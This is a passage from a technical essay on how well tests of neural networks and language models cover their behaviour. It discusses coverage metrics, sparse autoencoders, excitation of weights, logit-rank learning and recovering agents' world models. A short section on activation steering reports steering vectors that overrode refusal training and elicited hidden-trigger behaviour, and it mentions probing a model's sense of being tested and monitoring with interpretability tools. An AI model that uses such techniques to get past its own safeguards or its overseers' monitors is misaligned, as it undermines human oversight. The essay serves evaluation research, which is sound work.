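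It was also easy to raise coverage in unhelpful ways. In one experiment with handwritten digits, Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage by about 40 percent, and the network then read 45 percent of the images as an 8. Pictures of eights tend to activate more neurons, so making every image look a little like an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how researchers retrained networks on tests with higher coverage, but the networks' quality didn't improve accordingly.

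One can object that coverage is not meant for finding faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that a test suite made up of edge cases may expose many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. They are right, and this matters for verification, because a tester who has found no faults wants to know how much of the model's behaviour that result applies to. But a coverage measure can show this only if the errors depend on what it counts, and the weak correlations suggest that single neurons are mostly the wrong things to count.

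### From neurons to directions

Kim and colleagues mainly target a newer measure that comes closer to the information matrix. It starts from the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which is the information matrix divided by the number of tests, except that the average activations are subtracted first. It then adds up the absolute values of all the entries, which loses the information about directions. For example, if two neurons each have a variance of 4 and vary independently, the total is 8. If they instead always rise and fall together, all four entries are 4 and the total is 16, so the second test suite scores twice as high even though it leaves one direction completely untested.

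Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which is 16 for the independent neurons and 0 for the pair that moves together. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's best designs also maximise the determinant. Kim and colleagues note that a second problem would remain, because a score based on averages can fall as the suite grows. Activations of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding tests at 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the tester now knows more. Using the information matrix itself would avoid this, because it is a sum and an extra test can't reduce the energy in any direction.

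They also complain that the measure has no maximum, so developers have no natural point at which to stop testing. The error bound based on leverage would provide one, since developers could stop once the error is small enough for the property in question. This only works if the response is linear in the activations, and the clown example shows how it can fail to be.

The parent can work out the feature vector of a planned push before making it, but a developer has to run the model on a prompt to find its internal features, and by then the developer also has the response. Leverage therefore can't reduce the number of prompts the developer has to run, but it could save a lot of grading, which is often the expensive part. A developer could run a million real prompts, compute the leverage of each one relative to the tests already graded, and send only those with the highest leverage to human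 graders.

### Sparse autoencoders

*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) calls the use of neuron coverage on large language models largely unexplored. One difficulty is that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Many interpretability researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People can give many of these directions a plausible label, such as "legal language" or "apology".

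*Less is Enough* (2026) measures a dataset's coverage by counting the dictionary features that its texts activate, and uses the gaps to decide what new training data to generate. A developer could audit a benchmark the same way, by listing the features that appear in real conversations but that the benchmark never activates. The list would show in readable form what the benchmark omits, which a determinant cannot do. *Less is Enough* also proves that the count measures coverage exactly, while grouping texts by similarity only approximates it. The proof is correct but shows little, because it defines coverage as the count.

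*RACC* (2026) narrows the measure to safety. It extracts directions in a model's internal activity that represent safety concepts, and its simplest score is the share of these concepts that at least one prompt in the test suite activates above a small threshold. A stricter score counts a concept only if it is among the most strongly activated for at least one prompt. A third divides each concept's range of activation into intervals and measures how many the tests reach. The intervals are an improvement because a model may respond to a strong hint of danger but not a faint one, and recording only whether a concept was activated would hide the difference.

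These measures use better units than neuron coverage, but they are still checklists. Two features can each be ticked off without ever appearing in the same prompt, so the tests can still miss their combination. The list of features also depends on how the dictionary was trained, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues conclude in *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (2025). If the dictionary's training text never contained a certain kind of situation, the dictionary may have no entry for it, and a benchmark could score 100 percent without testing it.

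### Directions that training left open

Parameters are the remaining candidate. A small change to a network's weights changes its output almost linearly, so an input's feature vector could be the list of the output's sensitivities to each weight. But each measured output excites only one direction, so a model with a billion weights would need at least a billion measurements to excite every direction. Looking at which directions the training data excited is more practical, because training has to identify the weights from data much as an engineer identifies a swing.

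Sastry, who had worked on excitation with Boyd in the 1980s, returned to it in this setting. Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the signals that enter each layer as the inputs that excite its weights. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, one step of gradient descent on one example has the form

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, g\, h^\top,$$

where $h$ is the signal entering the layer, $g$ measures how the error depends on the layer's output, and $\eta$ is the step size. If a direction $v$ is perpendicular to every signal that arrives during training, then $h^\top v = 0$ and no step ever changes $Wv$. The layer's response along $v$ stays as the random starting weights left it, unless the developer adds a penalty that shrinks all weights. The training error can still reach zero.

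Such directions could help to explain adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes a network misclassify it. If the change moves a hidden signal along $v$, its effect depends on weights that the data never corrected. Nar and Sastry prove that, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units trained on squared error, the output can change by only a limited amount per unit of change in the input if gradient descent converges and the data are rich enough. Rich enough means that every hidden unit's information matrix, built only from the training inputs that activate that unit, has a positive smallest eigenvalue. This is demanding, since for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels every unit would need at least 3,072 training images that activate it.

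Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which worsens the problem because the excitation fades during training. Once the network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, that example hardly affects the weights. An example with a score of 10 on the correct side affects them about 6,000 times less than one with a score of 1. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary have much effect. For these, Nar and Sastry need a different condition, which is that examples activating the same hidden unit must be linearly independent.

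Nar and Sastry prove that in deep linear networks with a single output, every weight matrix converges to rank 1 under common training conditions, so all the signals after the first layer lie along a single line, however varied the training data. Real networks are nonlinear and surely keep more directions, but other researchers have observed low-dimensional signals in them too. Nar and Sastry conclude that adding more training data won't fix the problem effectively.

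They supply the missing excitation artificially. In linear regression, the standard penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ has the same effect as adding one imaginary measurement along each input coordinate, which raises every eigenvalue of the information matrix by $\lambda$. For a deep network, they add small perturbations to the signal entering every layer. At each training step, they look for the perturbations that push the output as high and as low as possible, and train the network to stay close to the right answer in both cases.

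Perturbing only the input wouldn't be enough. Suppose two input coordinates are zero in all the training data, and a hidden unit computes their product. If the perturbations are no larger than 0.02, the unit's output never exceeds 0.0004, so we learn almost nothing from training about how later layers respond to it. An unusual input at deployment could make that output large.

Nar and Sastry tested this on a four-layer network that told pictures of horses from pictures of planes. They measured how large a disturbance an attacker needed to make the network misclassify an image. Perturbing only the input during training made the training images much harder to attack but did little for new images. Perturbing every layer made both sets of images harder to attack. The largest perturbations, of size 0.02, worked best on new images, although they kept the training error from reaching zero. These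 results support the explanation, but one small network on an easy task doesn't show that unexcited directions are the main cause of fragility in large models.

Directions in the weights that training left untouched are good places for testers to look for strange behaviour. Testers could find some of them by training the same network from several random starts and searching for inputs on which the copies disagree, though few developers can afford to train a frontier model several times. The method would also miss anything that training taught consistently. For example, a reward that favoured creature metaphors in OpenAI's models strongly excited the corresponding direction, and the models started mentioning goblins.

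### Exciting a direction by hand

A tester can also perturb the hidden layers of a trained model. In activation steering, the tester adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations while the model generates text, then reads the output. Mack and Turner, in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), used this to look for behaviours they hadn't specified in advance. They fixed the vector's length and searched for directions that most changed a later layer's activations, reasoning that a large internal change probably means a different behaviour. Some of the vectors they found overrode a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and others brought out behaviour that normally required a hidden trigger.

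The tester picks a direction and excites it directly, without having to plan a conversation that leads there. Testers can apply the same technique to a model's sense of being tested, hoping to see how the model acts when it believes the situation is real.

Steering may put a network in a state that no prompt can produce, as may feeding it continuous vectors in place of tokens. A frightening output would then be evidence only about how the network behaves under conditions that prompts never create. Steering can also hide behaviour, because a vector that is too long often turns the output into gibberish and obscures whatever a shorter one would have shown.

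As a partial check on whether a steered state is natural, the tester can build an information matrix from the activity that real prompts produce and compute the state's leverage. If the leverage is far higher than for any real prompt, the state is probably unnatural. Low leverage is less informative, because a state that no real prompt produces can also have it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not all language model features are linear* (2024), found that some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. If real activity lies on a circle centred on the origin, the centre has zero leverage even though no day of the week puts the model there.

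It therefore seems best to treat a steered behaviour as a lead. The tester can search for text that produces similar activity, and a prompt that brings out the same behaviour without steering shows that users can reach it. If the search fails, the tester knows that the network contains the behaviour but not whether users can reach it. Finding nothing alarming through steering proves even less, since the tester will have tried only a few directions, layers and lengths.

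Tools for reading a network's internal activity are improving. In a December 2026 update from Anthropic, Lindsey reports that translating activity into text is proving tractable, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. Lindsey also warns that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are probably already good enough to help a developer decide what to test next, since a wrong label there only wastes a probe. Mistakes matter more in an error bound, because a single missing feature can make the bound meaningless.

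Many internal directions may also have no effect on what the model writes. A tester who cares only about outputs could define the directions from the outputs instead. The number of directions needed to reproduce the model's log-probabilities over many prompts and continuations is called the logit rank.

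## Learning a language model's behaviour from queries

A developer can define directions from a model's outputs, without a list of scenario factors or a dictionary of internal features. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) finds such directions by comparing how a model continues many different texts. The closest result to an excitation theorem for language models is in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), which proves that a tester can learn the whole model from queries if there are few enough directions.

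### Histories and futures

Suppose a tester collects some openings of texts, called histories, and some continuations, called futures. They join each history $h$ to each future $f$, run the model on the joined text $h\circ f$, and record the probability of every possible next token $z$. The extended logit matrix has a row for each history and a column for each pair of a future and a next token. Its entries are

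$$\mathcal{L}_{h,(f,z)} = \log P(z \mid h\circ f) - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'\in\Sigma}\log P(z' \mid h\circ f),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the vocabulary. These entries are mean-centred logits. The second term subtracts the average over the vocabulary, so an entry of 2 means that $z$ is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as a typical token.

If the columns include every possible future, each history's row contains all the information needed to continue from that history. If two histories have the same row, the model's later output cannot show which one preceded it.

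A model has logit rank $d$ if no such matrix has rank above $d$, whichever histories and futures the tester picks. Each entry is then an inner product $\phi(h)^\top\psi(f,z)$ of two $d$-dimensional vectors, one for the history and one for the column. This is the familiar linear model with $\phi as the feature map, except that the tester only has to assume that $\phi$ exists and doesn't have to know it in advance.

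Taking logarithms of the probabilities can greatly reduce the rank of the matrix. Take a model that writes $n$ random bits and then repeats them. After the first $n$ bits, each history has a different continuation, so a matrix of probabilities has rank $2^n$. The logits for each repeated bit depend on only one earlier bit, so $n+1$ directions are enough for a matrix of logits. For 100 bits, that is 101 directions instead of about $10^{30}$.

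If the only future is the empty one, the network's design keeps the rank low. Its last layer multiplies an internal vector by a fixed matrix, so the rank can't exceed the length of that vector. This limit doesn't apply to longer futures, and the rank could grow exponentially with their length, so experiments are needed to find out whether it stays low in a real model.

### A linear system switched by tokens

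Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank at most $d$, for texts of a fixed length, exactly when one can write it as a linear system with a state of $d$ numbers:

$$z_t \sim \text{softmax}(B_t x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = A_{z_t,t}\,x_{t-1}.$$

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. At each step, the system draws a token $z_t$ using the current state, and that token selects the matrix that updates the state. In 2017, Foerster and others proposed a version of this system, the Input Switched Affine Network, as an interpretable language model.

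For one direction of the proof, fixing a future determines the matrices that its tokens select. The product of these matrices maps the state after any history to the next logits, so those logits are linear in the state's $d$ numbers. For the other direction, we choose $d$ histories of a given length whose rows span the rows of all histories of that length. The state is then the list of coefficients that express the current row as a combination of those $d$ rows.

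The state in Bhargava and colleagues' scheme keeps growing, but a model of low logit rank has a state of fixed size, as a swing does. Unlike the swing's, the model's rule of motion changes with each token.

### How low the rank is in practice

Golowich and colleagues measured five trained models with one to seven billion parameters, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. For the main test, they took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia passages of at most 200 characters. A history and a future usually came from different passages, so most of the joined texts made little sense. A complete matrix would have been too large to store, so for each future they kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow it, which still left about five billion entries.

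They then computed the singular values, which measure the size of the matrix along each of its main directions. The squared singular values have the same sum as the squared entries of the matrix. The $i$-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha \approx 0.536$ for the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-7b and slightly above $1/2$ for most of the other matrices.

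The sum of $i^{-2\alpha}$ over all $i$ is finite only when $\alpha$ is greater than $1/2$. Above this threshold, a fixed number of directions captures any given share of the total, however large the matrix becomes. Below it, the number needed grows in proportion to the matrix's size. An untrained copy of the one-billion-parameter OLMo had an exponent of about 0.374. If that law held exactly, capturing half the total would take roughly 6 percent as many directions as there are histories.

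A tester can never build the full matrix, so the finding matters only if it persists as the matrix grows. Golowich and colleagues compared the matrices they built with parts of them that had 2, 4, 8 and 16 times fewer entries, and the exponent hardly changed. They got similar results with scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and general web text. The low-rank structure appeared early in training.

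The untrained copy is an important control because logits can look regular for reasons unrelated to language. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) sorted the logits for a single context and found that they fell along a neat curve, but sorted random numbers can produce much the same shape.

I would still be careful with "a fixed number of directions", because 0.536 is only just above the threshold.

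If the singular values of an infinite matrix followed that law exactly, about 9,000 directions would capture half the total, and about $4\times10^{13}$ would capture 90 percent. These figures are rough, because they change greatly with the exponent and the fit leaves out the largest singular value. Golowich and colleagues note in an appendix that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. It is already close to the value at which the total would become infinite.

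Golowich and colleagues later measured the error. They generated 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens with the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and approximated the matrix with ranks $d$ from 5 to 500. The average absolute error in a logit fell in proportion to about $d^{-0.1}$, and was nearly the same for much smaller parts of the matrix. At that rate, raising the rank a hundredfold reduces the error by only 37 percent, and halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank.

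The directions seem to reflect meaning. For a history about an airstrip in Nigeria, the closest row belonged to a history about a Canadian military base that had partly become an airport. Linear relations between histories also mostly held when Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens of all the futures into nonsense. Different trained models shared many of these relations. So a tester may learn much about how histories are related even from futures that no user would write.

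### Learning from surprises

The learning algorithm treats each position in a text separately. In outline, the tester does the following:

1. Start with a small set of test futures for each position.

2. Draw many histories from the model and query their logits on the test futures. Choose some of them as basis histories, so that nearly every other history is a combination of these with coefficients between −2 and 2.

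3. Draw new texts from the model. At each position, find coefficients that write the text so far as a combination of basis histories and that match on all the test futures.

4. Use the same coefficients to predict the logits on futures outside the test set, taken from the new texts, and query the model to check. If a prediction is off by more than a set threshold, add that future to the test set and go back to step 2.

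5. Stop when every check passes. The stored logits are now enough to generate text without querying the original model again.

A toy case with three columns shows what happens at a surprise. Two basis histories have the rows $(2, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 2, 1)$, and the test set contains only the first two columns. A new history has the entries 2 and 1 there, so its coefficients must be 1 and 0.5. The predicted row is

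$$1\cdot(2,0,1) + 0.5\cdot(0,2,1) = (2,\,1,\,1.5).$$

The tester queries the third column and gets 4, which means this token is about 55 times as likely as a typical token. The prediction was 4.5 times. No combination of the two basis rows gives $(2,1,4)$, so the new history contains a direction that the basis lacked. The tester adds the third column to the test set and the new history to the basis.

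If a later history has the entries 4, 3 and 6, its coefficients on the three basis rows are all 1. If the basis rows have the entries 1, 3 and 2 in a fourth column, the predicted entry for the history in that column is their sum, 6. If the model's answer is also 6, the tester has no reason to add anything.

Golowich and colleagues solve for the coefficients at all earlier positions together, using a linear program that keeps every coefficient within fixed limits. This avoids the growth in errors that could occur with a simpler method, which would compute once how each token changes the coefficients and then apply these changes in sequence. Each step of that method could multiply the size of the coefficients by about the number of basis histories. With 100 basis histories and 20 tokens, small errors could grow by a factor of $10^{40}$.

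### Why the surprises run out

Suppose first that the rank is exactly $d$ and the logits are exact. Let $v$ be the difference between a history's true vector $\phi(h)$ and the combination of basis vectors that the tester chose for it. The two agree on every test future, so $v$ is perpendicular to the vectors of all those futures. A surprise is a future whose vector is not perpendicular to $v$. That vector can't be a combination of the earlier ones, so it adds a dimension to their span. The span has at most $d$ dimensions, so there can be at most $d$ surprises.

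With small errors, $v$ is only nearly perpendicular to the test futures, and a counting argument called the elliptical potential lemma takes over. Let $M$ be the information matrix of the test futures, with a small multiple of the identity added so that it has an inverse. For a surprising future with vector $\psi$,

$$(v^\top\psi)^2 \;\le\; (v^\top M v)\,(\psi^\top M^{-1}\psi).$$

The left side is large because the prediction failed. The first factor on the right is comparatively small because the predictions fit the test futures. The second factor, the leverage of the new future, must therefore be high. This can't happen often, by the same determinant argument that limits the number of diversions in Mania and colleagues' active exploration.

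The lemma limits the number of surprises at each position to at most a constant times $d\log(BRd/\gamma)$, where $B$ and $R$ bound the lengths of $v$ and $\psi$, and $\gamma$ is the error tolerated on the test futures. The logarithm can be large. In the worst case that Golowich and colleagues consider, both lengths can grow like the number of possible texts, which makes the logarithm about 460 for 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. An error counts as a surprise only if it exceeds $\gamma$ by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, so larger errors can go unnoticed when there are more directions.

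### Why the tester has to choose the prompts

Golowich and colleagues use a problem called noisy parity to show that learning the same things from a large collection of the model's ordinary outputs can fail, even at rank 2.

A model could write 100 random bits and then a final bit that depends on a secret subset of the 100 positions. The final bit is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, except that the model flips it 10 percent of the time. At any point in the text, the earlier bits affect the rest only through whether the number of ones so far in the secret positions is odd or even. The matrix therefore has at most two distinct rows, and the logit rank is at most 2.

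A few hundred samples normally contain enough information to determine the subset, because the right subset predicts the last bit in about 90 percent of samples and each wrong one in about half. But there are $10^{30}$ subsets to try, and no single bit is correlated with the last bit unless the subset contains only that bit. A tester could find the subset by solving a system of linear equations if there were no random flips, but cryptographers assume that no efficient method exists when there are. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (August 2026) still relies on this assumption to separate easy learning problems from hard ones.

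A tester who can choose the prompts needs only 101 queries. The first prompt is 100 zeros, after which the probability that the next bit is 1 is 10 percent. Each of the other 100 prompts changes a single zero to a one. If the probability rises to 90 percent, that position belongs to the subset.

The obstacle here is computing time, not a lack of excitation. The random samples contain the answer, but finding it would take far too long. A developer with a huge archive of ordinary conversations could likewise have enough data to determine the model's rule but no practical way to work it out.

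The algorithm also needs the answers to its queries to be logits. A tester with grey-box access may get these, but one with black-box access usually has to estimate them. Suppose one history gives two tokens the logits $(60, 0)$ and another gives them $(60, 30)$. Even a billion samples from each would almost certainly contain only the first token, so the histories would look identical. But the algorithm combines rows of logits, and if a combination divides both of these rows by 60, the first token's probability becomes 73 percent for the first history and 62 percent for the second.

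Golowich and colleagues show that samples can replace logits if the logits are small, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the size of the logits. For logits between $-10$ and $10$ and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, their bound is around $5\times10^{13}$ samples for a single prompt, before accounting for the required precision. Some providers let users raise the sampling temperature, which divides all the logits by a chosen number and makes rare tokens common enough to measure. It is an open problem whether an efficient method can work from samples alone when the logits are large and the temperature is fixed.

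### What a verifier gets from it

With this method, the tester no longer has to guess the feature map, which was one of the largest obstacles to applying the error bound. The tester can also measure how well a given number of directions reproduces the logits, at least on a sample of texts.

Golowich and colleagues tried a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With rank 4,000, the learned model produced readable but odd sentences. In one story, a baby bear "was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". Two short samples show that the method can pick up grammar and the general form of a story, but they don't measure how closely the learned model matches the original.

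A high rank also makes the learned system large. Written out in full, a token-switched system with 4,000 directions has a matrix of 16 million numbers for each token, while the original network has about 8 million parameters in total. To verify a claim about a whole class of inputs, a developer needs a description much shorter than the network, and this one is longer. It is linear once the tokens are known, however, which may make it easier to analyse.

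For larger models, the theorem itself is far from practical. It promises a learned model within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original after about

$$\frac{T^{13}\,d^4\,|\Sigma|^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

queries, where $T$ is the length of the texts, and leaves out logarithmic factors. For 20 tokens, 100 directions, a vocabulary of 100,000 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $10^{49}$. This is tiny compared with the $10^{100}$ possible texts, but nobody could run that many queries. Theorists often accept large exponents in a first proof, and later work may well reduce them.

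The required accuracy is a more serious gap. The proof applies only if the average error of the rank-$d$ approximation is below about $d^{-9.5}$, and the measured error falls like $d^{-0.1}$. Doubling the rank makes the requirement about 700 times stricter and reduces the error by 7 percent, so a tester who raises the rank gets further from meeting the condition. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on $d$. Without such an algorithm, the theorem doesn't apply to any model they measured.

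Even a much better theorem of this kind would leave a problem for verification, because its guarantee is an average over the model's own text. The distance $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of texts. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the learned model writes a certain kind of insult in 0.2 percent of texts, the original does so in at most 1.2 percent. But the two models could reply completely differently to any group of prompts that together open less than 1 percent of texts. Almost any specific request a user might type is rarer than that. The model generates these texts on its own, and users may write prompts that it would hardly ever produce.

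Queries can miss rare directions for the same reason. In the October paper, which assumes an exactly low rank, Golowich and colleagues point out that some of the rank may come from sequences too rare for any algorithm to find. They guarantee only that few histories involve a missing direction. For texts of 20 tokens and an allowed error of 0.01, one history in 4,000 at each position can still involve one. A low rank does little to rule out rare behaviour, because a trigger word that shifts all later logits by a fixed amount may add only one or two directions to a model that has thousands.

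The December algorithm can't easily search for such cases, because each of its queries joins the beginning of one sampled text to a stretch of another, with at most one arbitrary token between them. This restriction lets the proof work with an average error, since it avoids strange texts where the low-rank approximation might fail, but it also rules out most of the strange texts that a verifier would want to try.

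A tester could instead take the new texts in step 3 from people who are trying to provoke bad behaviour. If the low-rank approximation holds for these texts too, the same limit on the number of surprises applies, because each surprise still uses up one of a limited number of directions. The search would therefore end, and the tester would then know that the learned model predicts the original well on texts like the ones those people wrote.

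## Recovering the world model an agent acts on

A developer may want to know what an agent that works for hours with tools expects its actions to do, as well as what text it will write. A developer who knew the agent's world model and goal could work out its plan in situations that nobody has tested. The world model could then serve as a short description of the agent's behaviour, which the weights don't provide. To recover the world model, a tester can give the agent different goals and observe its actions. The goals play the role of inputs in persistent excitation. If they all depend on the same few facts about the environment, the tester learns nothing from the agent's choices about how it models the rest.

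### Either-or goals

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt, considers an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability $P$. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the loading bay, press the button, and see the door open", and its depth $n$ is the number of steps.

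The failure rate $\delta$ is relative to the best possible policy. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest that any policy could achieve. For example, if the best policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 45 percent of the time.

Say the tester wants to know how likely the door is to open when the agent presses the button. They set a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways:

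- turn left first, and then have the door open on at most $k$ of the next 10 tries;
- turn right first, and then have it open on more than $k$ of them.

The first turn commits the agent, so a good agent turns towards the more likely outcome. The tester raises $k$ from zero and notes the value at which the agent switches from right to left.

If the door opens with probability 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38 percent and the chance of at most three is 65 percent. An optimal agent therefore switches at $k = 3$, and dividing 3 by the 10 tries gives the correct estimate of 0.3. A worse agent, with $\delta = 0.5$, may choose either option at $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, because the less likely outcome is still more than half as likely as the other. It can therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

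The tester only needs to see the agent's first turn, so the agent never has to try the door. A binary search over $k$ reduces the number of queries further. The tester recovers the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues note that this proves the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### How accurate the recovered model is

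Each try adds two steps to the goal and the initial turn adds one, so 25 tries make a goal of depth 51. The theorem bounds the error of the estimate $\hat P$ by

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, the error is at most about 0.11. The same bound holds even for an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if the goals are about nine times as deep.

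With $P = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The queries show why. At $k = 0$, turning left means betting that the door will never open in 25 tries. The chance of that is 78 percent, so the agent turns left, and it does the same for every larger $k$. It would give the same answers if the door could never open, so the tester would estimate the probability as zero either way. Even an optimal agent would answer differently only if the door were more likely than not to open at least once, which takes 69 tries. A one-in-a-million event would need about 693,000. A verifier testing whether an agent understands a rare accident may therefore recover a world model in which the accident never happens.

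Deeper goals would help if the failure rate stayed the same, since the bound goes to zero for any $\delta$ below 1. However, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that no imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit at every depth. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that manages one step 99 percent as often as the best policy manages a hundred such steps in a row only 37 percent as often.

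They propose certifying one transition at a time. The tester asks the agent to choose between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ successes, and for a certified transition the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, this gives 0.043 instead of 0.11. But the second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, and for $P = 0.01$ the bound is 0.013, which is larger than the probability.

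The procedure certifies a transition only if the true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so the tester has to know that probability already. The original theorem has a similar problem, because a tester can't measure $\delta$ without knowing how well the best policy would do, which depends on $P$. The method is therefore better suited to examining an agent in a simulator than to learning about an unfamiliar environment. It is still useful to a verifier, who usually cares more about the agent than about the environment.

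In a small simulated world, Lu and colleagues found much lower errors for certified transitions than for the others. This is weak evidence, because certification selects the transitions where the agent's choices agree with the truth. A 625-cell maze gives a better test. The agent took nearly optimal routes to a key and a door that the researchers put at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

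### Which goals excite the world model

A tester who sets only one-step goals can't recover the world model from an agent's choices, however much the agent knows. If an agent has to get a lamp lit at the next step and flips the left switch, the tester learns that the left switch is at least as likely to work as the right one. But both might always work, or both might almost never work. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any transition probability. Either-or goals avoid this problem because the agent has to compare an action's chance of success with the same action's chance of failure, rather than with another action's chance of success.

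A tester who can see the agent's internal values is in a better position. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning compute a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward they expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show that these values satisfy a linear equation,

$$M\,P(s,a) = Q(s,a),$$

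where $P(s,a)$ lists the probabilities of the next states and $Q(s,a)$ lists the action's value for each goal. The matrix $M$ has a row for each goal and a column for each next state, and its entries say how much each state is worth for each goal. If the rank of $M$ equals the number of states, only one world model fits.

Suppose an action can take a robot to the kitchen, the garden or the hall between them. These places have values of 1, 0 and 0.5 for the goal of reaching the kitchen, and 0, 1 and 0.5 for the goal of reaching the garden. If the robot values the action at 0.5 for both goals, it may be certain that it will end up in the hall, or it may expect the kitchen or the garden with equal probability. Testing more goals can't distinguish these two beliefs if the hall's value is always the average of the kitchen's and the garden's. A goal that gives the hall a value of 1 and the other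 places 0 can distinguish them, because the action is worth 1 under the first belief and 0 under the second.

Letcher and colleagues' algorithm, P-learning, starts from a guess at the world model and adjusts it until it agrees with the Q-values. It never corrects the guess in directions the goals don't cover, just as the adaptive rule for the swing never corrected an unexcited parameter. In a random environment with $N$ states, the tester generally needs $N$ goals. Fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states and the tester knows which. In a deterministic environment, almost any single goal is enough, because its values normally differ from state to state and so show where each action leads. Changing how heavily the agent weights future rewards, or which policy it follows, can't always replace a second goal.

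In practice, training on a few goals can be enough to recover a useful world model. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then extracted the agent's world model. Plans made with that model were close to optimal for goals the agent had never trained on, including reaching a particular speed. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, compared with 0.00012 for the extracted model. But the arm's physics was deterministic, which is the easy case. Letcher and colleagues haven't tested whether the method scales to very large environments, and it needs Q-values, which a language model doesn't normally compute.

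### Agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. At every depth, each agent failed completely on some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average errors, over ten agents for each amount of training, were still fairly low:

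| Training steps | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 100 | Depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals halved the error for the agents with the most training but hardly helped for those with the least, presumably because those agents' world models were wrong. The possible outcomes of an action had an average probability of at least 0.2, so an error of 0.031 is small for a typical outcome but not for a rare one.

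These agents were an easy case in one respect, because each planned with an explicit world model. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model that is known to exist, but not how well the algorithm would work on an agent that learned by trial and error and has no separate model.

The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption but requires $\delta$ to be below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal and still meet the performance requirement, and a tester would learn nothing from its choices. Removing the assumption also increases the error bound, from 0.11 to 0.19 with $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 25 tries. A black-box tester would have to repeat each query to find out which option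 the agent chooses more often.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent can't see the state properly, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals have no deadline. A blind agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the button as many times as it needs to, so it only has to get the first turn right. To do that reliably, it must know how likely the door is to open.

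This result depends on the tester stating the goals in terms of the environment's real state. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, a blind agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to finish quickly. Both points matter for a language-model agent, which sees a customer's systems only through text and usually has limited time.

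Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Written formally, a goal such as "at most 12 successes in 25 tries" has to list millions of acceptable sequences. The agent only needs to choose between $r$ successes in a row and $s$ failures in a row, which have probabilities $P^r$ and $(1-P)^s$. For an optimal agent, the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$.

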